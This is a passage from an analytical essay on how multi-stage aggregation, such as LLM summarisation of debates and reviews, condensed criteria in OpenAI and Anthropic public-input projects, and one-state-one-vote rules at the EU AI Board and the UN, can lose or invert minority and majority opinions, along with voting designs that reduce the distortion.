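- **One extra stage:** the model first summarises each speech separately, using a template with headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then writes the debate summary from these notes.
- **Two extra stages:** the model also combines all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals into four separate summaries before writing the final one.

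Ordinary measures of summary quality can miss serious mistakes. In the paper's toy debate, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard similarity measure, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had another model extract what the summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with what the speaker actually said. Under this method the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Human annotators judged 96% of the extractions they checked to be accurate.

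The table shows the scores implied by the paper's fitted equations for the first, middle and last speakers. A score near zero means that almost nothing from the speech survived in recognisable form.

| Model | Extra stages | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
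| GPT-5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, two extra stages improved coverage of the middle and last speakers, partly by reducing coverage of the first. GPT-5 had little order bias to begin with. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

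Cunningham and colleagues conclude that staging reduces order bias in every model, but the effect depends on the number of stages. With one extra stage, Phi-4's bias got worse because its summaries covered the last speaker much better without covering the middle speaker any better. The same happened with Gemma 3, another small model. With two extra stages, Phi-4 covered the speakers almost equally, but it covered all of them poorly.

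Extra tiers can help when a language model summarizes a debate, although they do harm in majority voting, where each tier discards margins. A model that reads one speech at a time can't skip the middle of the debate, and its notes are shorter and easier to compare than the speeches. The template may also matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which summarizing in stages improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but made other kinds of summary worse.

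Staging didn't remove the other biases. Summaries were generally less faithful to speeches in languages with less training data, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The researchers suggest that some of this gap may come from the translations, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The estimates for the rarest languages are uncertain because there were few speeches in them.

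Summaries by the Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern only when it summarised in stages, because its direct summaries left out so many speakers that differences between parties were hard to detect. An organiser who stopped checking after fixing the order bias could miss this uneven coverage.

Order mattered here but not clearly in DeliberationBank, likely in part because comments can repeat the same view. If 200 of 1,000 comments express a view, a model can skip the middle of the list and still find it. In a debate, a summary needs to cover each speaker by name, so a model that skips a speech loses it completely. The two studies also used different models and measures.

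### Combining opinions before writing

Another approach takes the decision about the group's view away from the model that writes the summary. In Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, the material is film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with 914 films in the test set and about 94 reviews per film. The method has three steps:

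1. A language model records whether each review is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
2. A formula from logic, called belief merging, combines the reviews into one judgement on each aspect.
3. A language model turns those judgements into sentences and then into a short paragraph.

The formula considers every possible set of seven judgements and picks the one with the least total disagreement with the critics. Let n be the number of critics who mention an aspect and c their average score for it, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Then

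disagreement if the group's judgement is positive = n(1 − c)

disagreement if the group's judgement is negative = nc

The total is the sum over the seven aspects, so each one can be decided separately. The result for an aspect is "positive" whenever c is above one half. If every critic's score is 0 or 1, this is a majority vote on each aspect.

Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but in this form it also discards the size of the majority. Only an exact tie produces a value between positive and negative. Since overall success is one of the seven aspects, the merged judgements could be positive on a film's overall success but negative on most of the other aspects, as in the bundling paradoxes.

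The results are still useful. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of ten on how well they covered the opinions in the reviews.

| Model writing the summary | Straight from the reviews | After belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 |

The two small Llama models improved greatly with the extra step, partly because they sometimes failed at the direct task. For one film, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. The stronger models did about as well without the extra step. With it, GPT-5's score for showing disagreement among critics fell from 6.66 to 5.13, which would be expected if the merged judgements no longer contained that disagreement. The resulting summaries mostly contrast different aspects of a film, such as strong performances and a weak plot,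 rather than critics' opposing views of the same aspect.

The advantage of this design is that anyone can check and change the combining rule. For example, the writer could receive "51% liked the script" instead of "the script is good". Aghaebe and colleagues describe a related 2025 method by Nannan Huang and others, in which the model extracts how often each opinion occurs before writing the summary. The method covered minority opinions better with large models but was less reliable with small ones, which had trouble extracting the frequencies.

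Software can also choose which opinions a language model is given to summarize. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, do this to reduce computing costs. Their simplest method sets quotas so that the selected comments match the full collection in sentiment, emotion and topic. It then takes comments in order of relevance, skipping any that would exceed a quota. They report that the resulting summaries of product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts cover the material better than those produced with standard methods.

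The selection is another tier, and it can also lose views. The method rounds each quota to a whole number, so with 50 places, a category that contains fewer than 1% of the comments gets none. Relevance depends on how often a comment uses the main topics' most typical words, so a comment that makes an unusual point in unusual words may rank last, even when there is room in the quotas. But both effects are visible in the published procedure, unlike a model's unexplained omissions.

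### OpenAI's condensed criteria

The main evidence that condensing opinions can be harmless comes from OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The company collected the data from about 1,000 people in 19 countries as part of its wider public-input programme. Participants saw prompts that raised questions of value, such as a parent asking for help talking to a child about being gay. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

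After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts. The researchers released two versions:

- **CoVal-full** keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict.
- **CoVal-core** keeps at most four. Language models, with human review, merged similar criteria and selected the most highly rated ones that were compatible with each other.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the participants' dominant perspectives. To test both versions, they asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts, three per prompt. They scored the replies under each version and checked how often the scores put two replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking.

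| Comparison | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Full criteria and the crowd | 75% |
| Condensed criteria and the crowd | 76% |
| Full and condensed criteria | about 90% |

Cutting roughly 15 criteria to four therefore did not measurably worsen predictions of the crowd's ranking. An organiser who mainly wants to know which replies people like on average could reasonably use the shorter list.

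The test says much less about contested criteria, because the full version's scores largely ignore them too. The weight of a criterion in those scores is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

If 16 people all rate a criterion +4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. If eight of them rate it +8 and the other eight rate it −8, its average and weight are both zero, although these people care twice as much. The split is visible in the published CoVal-full data, but the opposing ratings cancel out in the score. A criterion with an average near zero is also unlikely to be among the four that CoVal-core keeps. The two versions can agree on 90% of pairs partly because neither score reflects the disagreement.

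In one published example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under one of the full criteria, the model should state a clear moral objection. Under another, it should stay neutral and not scold the user. The condensed list omits both. Its four criteria are that the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of hiring women, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. Two replies that meet these criteria get the same score even if only one lectures the manager.

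Averages across prompts can also hide losses. Suppose 10% of pairs are contested. The full criteria match the crowd on 58% of those and 78% of the rest, while the condensed criteria match it on 30% and 80%. Overall, the full version scores 76% and the condensed version 75%, so a one-point difference in the average would hide a 28-point difference on the contested pairs. These numbers are invented, but Hitzig and colleagues didn't report contested prompts separately, so their results don't rule out a similar gap.

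It is also easier for a score to match the majority's preference than to match individual preferences. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a score that ranks A first matches the majority but agrees with only 60% of individuals. In the study, individual raters chose the higher-scoring reply just over 60% of the time.

The new replies were also fairly similar to one another, because each set consisted of the crowd's original favourite and two rewrites of it. In the original study, where the replies were more varied, the full criteria matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the condensed ones on 58%. Guessing would give 50%, so condensing removed about a quarter of the full version's advantage over chance. The researchers point out that the two studies aren't directly comparable, and in the original study the same people wrote the criteria and ranked the replies. Still, the lower figures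 are a reason not to assume that four criteria will always do as well as 15.

### Does anyone measure the loss at each tier?

None of these studies tracks opinions through successive summaries to measure how much is lost at each stage. DeliberationBank has only one summarising step. Cunningham and colleagues compared procedures with different numbers of stages but scored only the final summaries, as did Aghaebe and colleagues. CoVal comes closest because it compares a list of criteria with a condensed version, but it measures whether the scores change rather than whose views are lost.

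The distinction matters because a small loss can grow over several steps. Suppose each of three summarising steps keeps 95% of common views and 85% of rare ones. The gap is 10 percentage points after the first step. After the third, about 86% of the common views and 61% of the rare ones survive, a gap of about 24 points. Real losses may not compound this regularly, and the parliamentary debates show that an extra step can improve coverage.

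The measurement wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could sample the original comments and check after every step whether the text still contains each person's view and gives a fair idea of how many people share it. Jigsaw's tools already save the quotes, opinion summaries, topic summaries and overview, so every run produces the material for such a test.

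## Regional panels and governing bodies

When a company consults the public about its AI models, its staff turn people's answers into rules and decide which to adopt. International bodies that deal with AI have a more familiar kind of tier, in which each state has one vote. Company consultations have so far mostly counted individuals in a single pool, so they avoid the inversions that one vote per state can produce, but they lose opinions in other ways.

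### From 1,000 people to a rule at OpenAI

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The study was part of the programme that also produced the CoVal criteria. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjective or contentious topics. As in CoVal, they ranked four replies to each prompt and rated criteria for a good reply. They also explained their rankings.

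A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same four replies by applying the Model Spec, so people did not have to read the document. On average, they agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

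The 80% figure could mean that four in five people agreed with the ranker on every question, or that everyone agreed on four-fifths of the questions and nobody agreed on the rest. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, which OpenAI thinks probably influences how it interprets the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's wording.

OpenAI then used two methods to draft changes that would close the biggest gaps. In the automated method, a reasoning model proposed new wording, and the ranker applied it to test whether agreement with the crowd improved. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes, and a reasoning model judged whether each written justification supported, opposed or didn't mention a change. The researcher picked up some subtler points, such as how much people would value a model's attention to indirect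 signs of suicidal intent. But reading every answer by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

Finally, staff reviewed the proposals alongside safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the data couldn't show, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Between a participant's ranking and a new rule there were thus three tiers:

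| Tier | What it passes up | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the Spec | The biggest gaps between the crowd and the ranker | Topics where most people agree with the Spec, along with any minority that objects |
| Drafting | Proposed changes to the text | Preferences that the crowd didn't share, and most individual reasons |
| Internal review | Changes to the Spec | Proposals that staff postpone or reject |

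OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements for future research. It is therefore unlikely to change the Spec over a question that splits people 55–45. If the existing text matches the minority's view, the 55% lose to the status quo, much as challengers lost in Galam's hierarchy when ties went to the incumbent.

The company also admits that it didn't check its final proposals with the participants. This is a particular problem for changes based on written reasons. Suppose that out of 1,000 written reasons, 60 support a change, 40 oppose it and 900 don't mention it. Most of the people who raised the subject are in favour, but these supporters are only 6% of the total, and those who didn't mention it might disagree if asked.

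OpenAI doesn't describe reducing each country's responses to a single verdict at any stage, so a narrow majority in one country couldn't cancel out a large majority in another. But pooling responses doesn't correct for countries being over- or underrepresented. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If 70% of the Americans and 42% of everyone else preferred reply A, A would win with 51% of the pooled responses. If the participants were typical of their countries, weighting by population would give A only 43%.

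The public does not vote in the last tier. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. This group can reject a change that most participants want. People can see and criticise such a veto when the company announces it, but an inversion can happen without anyone intending or noticing it.

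### Opinion groups in Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a different project, which gave groups a formal role. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write principles for a chatbot. The sample reflected the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements.

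Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed requests that a written principle couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, regardless of where they lived. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus:

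score = (estimated share of group A that agrees) × (estimated share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off score was therefore 0.723. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions for training.

With this cut-off, a statement that everyone in one group supports still needs at least 72.3% support in the other. If support is equal, it must be about 85% in both. A minority therefore can't get a statement adopted against the wishes of most participants, but a small group can block a popular one. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100. A statement supported by all of group A and 70 people in group B has 97% support overall, but it scores 0.70 and fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.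 Huang and colleagues deliberately departed from counting everyone in one pool, partly to protect against the "tyranny of the majority".

The number of groups also matters. Suppose everyone in group A and 75% of group B support statement X, while 86% of each group supports statement Y. X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.74. If the software splits group B into two groups with identical opinions, X falls to 0.56 and Y to 0.64, which puts Y ahead even though nobody has changed their mind.

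Participants mostly agreed with one another, which limits how much this could have affected the constitution. But the median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a different grouping could have changed whether some statements near it were included. The public's constitution shared only about half its concepts with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine dimensions the researchers tested, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

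### Recruiting by district

In We the People, Jigsaw and the polling organisation Napolitan Institute set out to hold a national conversation before the 250th anniversary of the United States. Berkness (2025), in *AI-Powered Polling Project Seeks to Map American Voices Before 250th Anniversary*, reports that they sought participants from all 435 congressional districts. The districts seem to have mattered only for recruitment, unlike in the two-tier elections for the House of Representatives.

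According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, more than 2,500 people gave their views in their own words and responded to other participants' ideas. They then voted on propositions that an AI system had written from all the conversations. Neither Jigsaw nor its partner describes any district-level verdicts. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reported the first conversation's results as the views of most participants.

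The first conversation had 2,400 participants, or between five and six per district, so a verdict from each district would have been a poor use of so few people. If each district had five people who chose between two options by coin toss, the option that won most districts would have fewer votes overall about 18% of the time.

The project did have a different tier, because a model wrote the propositions, so a view it left out couldn't receive votes. Jigsaw reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions. Its chief executive told Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, that the share who felt heard by fellow Americans rose from 40% to 68%. These figures suggest people valued the experience, but they don't show whether the propositions covered the most important disagreements. Jigsaw planned to condense the results again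 into a final declaration in July 2026.

### One state, one vote

The European AI Board advises the European Commission and EU member states on applying the EU's AI Act. The Board's *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) gives each state one vote. The Board first aims for consensus, but any member can request a formal vote. A proposal then needs a simple majority of the members, 14 of 27.

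The 14 least populous states, from Austria down to Malta, have 52.5 million of the EU's 452.2 million inhabitants, or 11.6%, according to the 2026 figures in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). If each of these governments followed a bare majority at home, 5.8% of the EU's people could carry a decision. This is the worst case, and it assumes that governments follow public opinion, which they may not on a technical guideline.

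In written votes, silence counts as agreement. The 13 most populous states, with 88% of the EU's people, could all object to a proposal and still lose if the other 14 didn't reply. They couldn't force the Board to discuss the proposal at a meeting either, because that also takes a majority of the members.

The Board cannot make law, but its opinion can matter to companies. The European Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes an assessment that the code of practice for general-purpose AI is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The voting rules date from September 2024 and call for a review after two years. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that governments had failed to agree in time on changes to the internal rules and that discussions about the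 Board's leadership were still unresolved.

At the United Nations, small states can have even more influence. Under UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, each member has one vote, and ordinary decisions need a majority of those voting yes or no. If all 193 members vote, 97 are enough. We can put an upper limit on the population of the 97 smallest by combining two estimates:

1. WFM Canada's *Binding UNGA decisions without Charter amendment* (2017) puts the 65 least populous members at 1% of the world's people.
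2. UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?* puts the 128 least populous at 8.4%, which leaves about 7.4% for the 63 states not in the smaller group.
3. The 32 smallest of those 63 can have at most 32/63 of that 7.4%, or 3.8%.
4. The 97 smallest members therefore have at most about 4.8%.

The estimates may come from different years, so the result is approximate. The table compares these rules with the qualified-majority rule in the Council of the European Union, where governments vote on laws. Under that rule, the states in favour must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

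| Decision | States needed | Smallest share of population they could have | Share of people needed if each state follows a bare majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Board, formal vote | 14 of 27 | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| UN General Assembly, ordinary decision | 97 of 193 | at most about 4.8% | at most about 2.4% |
| Council of the European Union, qualified majority | Enough to represent 65% of the population | 65% | 32.5% |

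The UN figures assume that every member votes. When some abstain or stay away, fewer votes are enough.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research on the technology's risks and benefits, under its one-state, one-vote rule. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) created the panel, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates, which must take account of expertise, geography and gender, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

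Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports more than 2,600 candidates. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list of 40 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. With 119 states voting yes or no, 60 votes would have been enough. The 60 smallest members have less than 1% of the world's people, though this hardly mattered here because the margin was so large.

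The states voted on the whole list of experts at once, which created a small bundling problem. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, so it abstained. The vote count alone doesn't show whether a state that abstained objected to one expert or to the panel itself.

The nationality limit means that India and China, which together have 35% of the world's population, can have at most 10% of the seats. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists an expert from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people. Members serve as individuals and assess evidence, so this is not the severe malapportionment it would be if they voted on behalf of their countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* raises the more relevant worry that the limit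 may keep out good scientists.

The resolution doesn't specify how members should settle disagreements when they write a report. The United Kingdom's representative urged them to agree on a procedure and publish it. Without one, readers won't know whether a sentence reflects near-unanimity or a narrow majority.

### Should groups count, or people?

Small states have an obvious reason to prefer equal votes. If the AI Board weighted votes by population, Malta would have 0.13% of the total and would almost never affect a result. WFM Canada's article accepts that equal voting gives many small states a significant voice at the UN. But it opposes the rule that important questions need a two-thirds majority, because the 65 least populous members, with 1% of the world's people, could block a decision.

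The UNPA Campaign also objects to how the Assembly distributes votes, and goes further by calling equal sovereignty an anachronism. It argues that the Assembly is strongly undemocratic from the standpoint of citizens rather than states. Equal votes for states also protect only communities that have a state. A language minority of ten million people spread across five countries might lose the vote in all five, and its preferences would then not appear in the governments' votes. A direct count would at least show how large it was.

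A small group can be protected without being given the power to impose its choice on everyone else. The opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI could block a statement but couldn't get one adopted against the majority. Under the AI Board's rule, the 14 smallest states can do both. One drawback of a veto is that it favours existing rules, including rules that a company wrote without asking anyone.

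Local groups know things that outsiders don't, which is another argument for tiers. China's representative at the UN wanted the panel's work to reflect the experiences and needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. A panel in Kenya might point out that an American emergency number is useless there. But the Kenyan panel can explain this in a sentence and send its vote counts as well. Local knowledge is a good reason to hold local discussions, but a weaker one for reducing each discussion to a single verdict.

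The argument from consent is harder to answer, because governments have to carry out much of what international bodies decide and can refuse to take part. The United States voted against the UN panel partly over sovereignty. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, called for guarantees that developing countries would have a fair part in governing AI. If votes were proportional to population, India and China together would need only another 15% of the world's people for a majority, and many smaller states might not join on those terms.

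This argument doesn't apply easily to a company's consultation. The Kenyans in OpenAI's study spoke for themselves, so a majority of them couldn't consent to anything on Kenya's behalf. The company could also count their individual rankings without asking any government to give up power. The case for counting people equally is therefore stronger for a chatbot's default behaviour than for a body of states that must enforce the result.

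Counting people equally also allows minorities to be heard. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that everyone in a public discussion should have an equal opportunity to contribute and be heard. They want AI summaries to preserve minority views while matching how opinions are distributed. An organiser can do both by explaining a minority's reasons in full and stating how many people hold them.

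### Has anyone found an inversion in an AI pipeline?

There seems to be no documented inversion in a working AI pipeline. OpenAI, Huang and colleagues, and Jigsaw don't report one, and the inversions in research on reward models come from constructed examples. This is weak evidence that inversions are rare, because finding one requires both the direct and the indirect result. A developer who pools everyone's votes has no reason to calculate group verdicts, and one who keeps only the group verdicts no longer has the individual votes needed for the direct result.

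OpenAI has published the data from its study on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. If a researcher can link rankings to participants' countries, the test has four steps:

1. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, find which one most participants preferred.
2. Sort the participants into a few regions, find each region's majority, and see which reply wins most regions.
3. Count the pairs for which the two results differ.
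4. Repeat the count many times with randomly formed groups of the same sizes.

The last step is necessary because each prompt had few reviewers. If about 1,000 people each reviewed five to 20 prompts from a set of roughly 1,000, like CoVal's, the average prompt had about five to 20 reviewers. Even without regional differences, three groups of five people who choose by coin toss produce an inversion 12.8% of the time. Regional opinion is a likely cause only if the real regions produce clearly more inversions than the random groups.

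Huang and colleagues have published anonymised votes from Collective Constitutional AI. Their two opinion groups can't produce an inversion, because an option that wins both groups also wins overall, so a researcher would have to sort the participants into at least three groups. On at least half of the statements, the smaller side had no more than 12.5% of the votes. It would need more than 25% for an inversion between groups with equal numbers of votes, so any cases would have to be among the more divisive statements. Each statement received roughly 140 votes on average, enough for several groups of a useful size.

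Researchers could use NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset to test for inversions inside a reward model, because the dataset now includes individual annotations. They could train one model on majority labels and another on the full split of opinions, then look for pairs of replies that the two models rank in opposite order. Comparing those pairs with the annotators' votes, pooled across similar prompts, would show which model's ranking contradicted the majority.

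## Designs that reduce the distortion

An organiser who holds everybody's votes can avoid an inversion between two options by counting all the votes in one pool. But the votes are often scattered. A panel may want to keep its members' answers private, or a small team may be unable to read every comment. The groups then have to send a summary instead of the full record, and what the summary includes largely determines which distortions remain.

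### Passing up tallies

Adding the panels' vote counts undid the inversion in the three-panel example. With more than two options, what a group needs to count depends on the voting rule. *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) examines what a group must report so that a coordinator can find the correct overall winner whatever votes the other groups add.

If a group reports only its winner, the coordinator may not be able to work out the overall majority winner. Suppose one group reports that *a* beat *b*, and another group then adds two votes for *b*. If the first group voted 3–0, *a* wins overall by 3–2. If it voted 2–1, *b* wins by 3–2. The report is the same in both cases, so the coordinator can't tell which option won. A few voting rules need only each group's winner. One sets a fixed order of priority among the options and elects the highest one that at least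 one person ranked first. It ignores how many people support each option, so few organisers would want it.

Chevaleyre and colleagues list what common rules need instead. A Condorcet method here means any rule that uses head-to-head results and elects the option that beats every rival, if there is one.

| Voting rule | What each group counts | Counts for 5 options | Counts for 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
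| Plurality | First choices for each option | 5 | 10 |
| Borda | Total points for each option | 5 | 10 |
| Condorcet methods | People who prefer x to y, for every x and y | 20 | 90 |
| Instant-runoff | People who rank x above every option in a set, for every x and every set | 75 | 5,110 |

(A group could leave out some of these counts, because they follow from the others and the group's size.)

The earlier example of two groups of 13 people shows how pairwise tables work. Under instant-runoff voting, A won in both groups, but B won when all 26 people voted together.

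| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5–8 | 7–6 | 12–14 |
| A against C | 8–5 | 10–3 | 18–8 |
| B against C | 8–5 | 10–3 | 18–8 |

The coordinator adds the two groups' tables and finds that B beats both rivals. The combined table also gives the Borda scores, since an option earns one point each time someone ranks it above a rival. B has 14 + 18 = 32 points, A has 30 and C has 16.

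Pairwise comparisons don't provide enough information to find the winner under every voting rule. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) proves that if each question leaves out at least one option, no set of questions is guaranteed to reveal the plurality or instant-runoff winner. Annotators giving AI feedback often see two replies at a time. A developer can work out a Borda or Condorcet winner from enough of those comparisons, but not which reply the most people would pick from the full list.

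Tallies also make a result easier to check. In *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues describe how this works in an election. Party observers watch the count in their own district, the district publishes its totals, and anyone can add them up. A panel's members could check a company's published figures in the same way.

### Why instant-runoff voting needs more

Under instant-runoff voting, a ballot's effect in later rounds depends on which options have dropped out, and a group can't know that from its own votes. In the example above, B had the fewest first choices in group 1, but C had the fewest across both groups. Group 1 therefore has to report how its members would choose between each pair of options, as well as their first choices.

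To support an instant-runoff count without sending its ballots, a group ranking m options must report m × (2^(m−1) − 1) totals. For 20 options that is about 10.5 million, far more than the number of people in most panels, so it is simpler to send the ballots. Election offices do something similar. RCTab's *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation v.1.2.1*, a guide to vote-counting software, states that instant-runoff voting and its relatives need the full set of ballots or vote records. Bristow Johnson (2023) objected in *Precinct Summability*, his testimony to Vermont's legislature, that moving ballot data to a central office makes the count less transparent than adding up published local totals.

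Counting in rounds avoids both the huge table and the transfer of ballots. Each group reports its first choices, the coordinator announces which option is eliminated, and the groups recount without it. With ten options, a group sends at most 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 counts instead of 5,110.

de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, study a version in which people don't rank anything in advance. Everyone names a favourite, and after each elimination only the people who supported the eliminated option name another. That option has the fewest supporters, so few people have to answer again. When ten options remain, at most a tenth of the people do, when nine remain, at most a ninth, and so on. Each person therefore gives at most about 2.4 answers on average, instead of a ranking of ten.

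The researchers prove that no other procedure can reduce the worst-case amount of information that voters send by more than a constant factor. However, people must stay available between rounds. De Panafieu and colleagues warn that people may give up or answer carelessly if a procedure requires too much effort.

### Privacy and noisy counts

A tally from a small group can reveal how its members voted. If a panel of five reports a 5–0 vote, everyone knows each member's vote. Full rankings can reveal even more. Ten options can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so someone buying votes could tell a person to put the lower options in an unusual order and then look for that ballot. *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules* (Karia and Lang) advises against publishing even anonymous lists of the options each person approves, partly for this reason.

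A group can often report less than its full tally. Karia and Lang show that when people approve as many options as they like and the options with the most approvals win, the coordinator needs only the differences between the options' totals in each group. With two options, each group can report the winner's lead. The three panels would send "A by 2", "A by 2" and "B by 80", and the coordinator would find that B leads by 76.

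The panels can hide even these figures. Suppose panels 1 and 2 agree on a secret random number, which panel 1 adds to its figure and panel 2 subtracts from its own. The other pairs do the same with their own numbers. The coordinator receives three meaningless figures, but the secret numbers cancel when it adds them, leaving the correct total. However, nobody can then check a single panel's count for mistakes, and if a panel drops out, the secret numbers it shared with the others no longer cancel.

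Another option is to add random noise to each report. The usual standard, differential privacy, limits how much one person's answer can change the probability of any report. If a panel adds noise from a suitable distribution to its lead, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 votes, one person's answer can change that probability by a factor of at most 2.7. A panel that chose A by two votes would then appear to have chosen B about 18% of the time. The noise is still very unlikely to change the overall result in the example, because B leads by 76 votes and the combined noise from three panels has a standard deviation of about five.

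Splitting the same people into smaller groups increases the total noise. If 5,000 people form three panels, the total noise is about five votes, but if they form 1,000 panels of five, it is about 89 votes, enough to hide a lead of 50.5% to 49.5%. An organiser who asks the same people many questions also needs to add more noise for each question, because every extra report reveals a little more about them.

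### Splitting a group's weight

Some institutions require a fixed weight for each group, as the United States does when it assigns electors to states. These institutions can still preserve most of the margins by dividing each group's weight in proportion to its votes. If each of the three panels has one unit of weight, A gets 0.51 + 0.51 + 0.10 = 1.12 units and B gets 1.88. With exact fractions and equal turnout, this gives the same result as adding the tallies.

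Errors return when panels can split their weight only into whole points. Suppose each panel has three points and divides them by vote share, rounded to the nearest point. A gets two points from each of the first two panels and none from the third, so B wins five to four. But if A had 46% in the third panel instead of 10%, A would get one point there and win five to four with 49.3% of all votes.

More points make the possible error smaller. With many equal groups and q points per group, where q is at least two, an option can win with a share as low as

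50% − 50%/q

That is 33% with three points, 45% with ten and 49.5% with a hundred. In the worst case for three points, about half of the groups give A just over 50%, which rounds up to two points, and the rest give it just over 17%, which rounds up to one.

Exact fractions don't correct for unequal turnout or for weights out of proportion to population, which is one reason proportional reforms still left inversions in Geruso and colleagues' simulations. The rule may also affect who votes. *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic* (Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment with one group of human voters and two simulated groups. Participants gave up as many as 200 points to vote and earned 1,000 points if their candidate won. They could see how much support each candidate was likely to have in their group.

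People on their group's majority side voted more often than a model of rational voters predicted, and people on the minority side voted less often than predicted. Both gaps were larger when the group split its weight proportionally than when it gave it all to the winner. Because the gaps are measured against a prediction, they don't establish that fewer minority voters took part under the proportional rule. Still, an organiser who relies on volunteers has a reason not to publish results while people are still voting.

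### How much should each group's verdict count?

If groups can send only verdicts, the organiser has to decide how much weight to give each one. In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose approached this question by asking how often one person's vote changes the overall result. This happens when the vote decides the group's verdict and that verdict decides the result.

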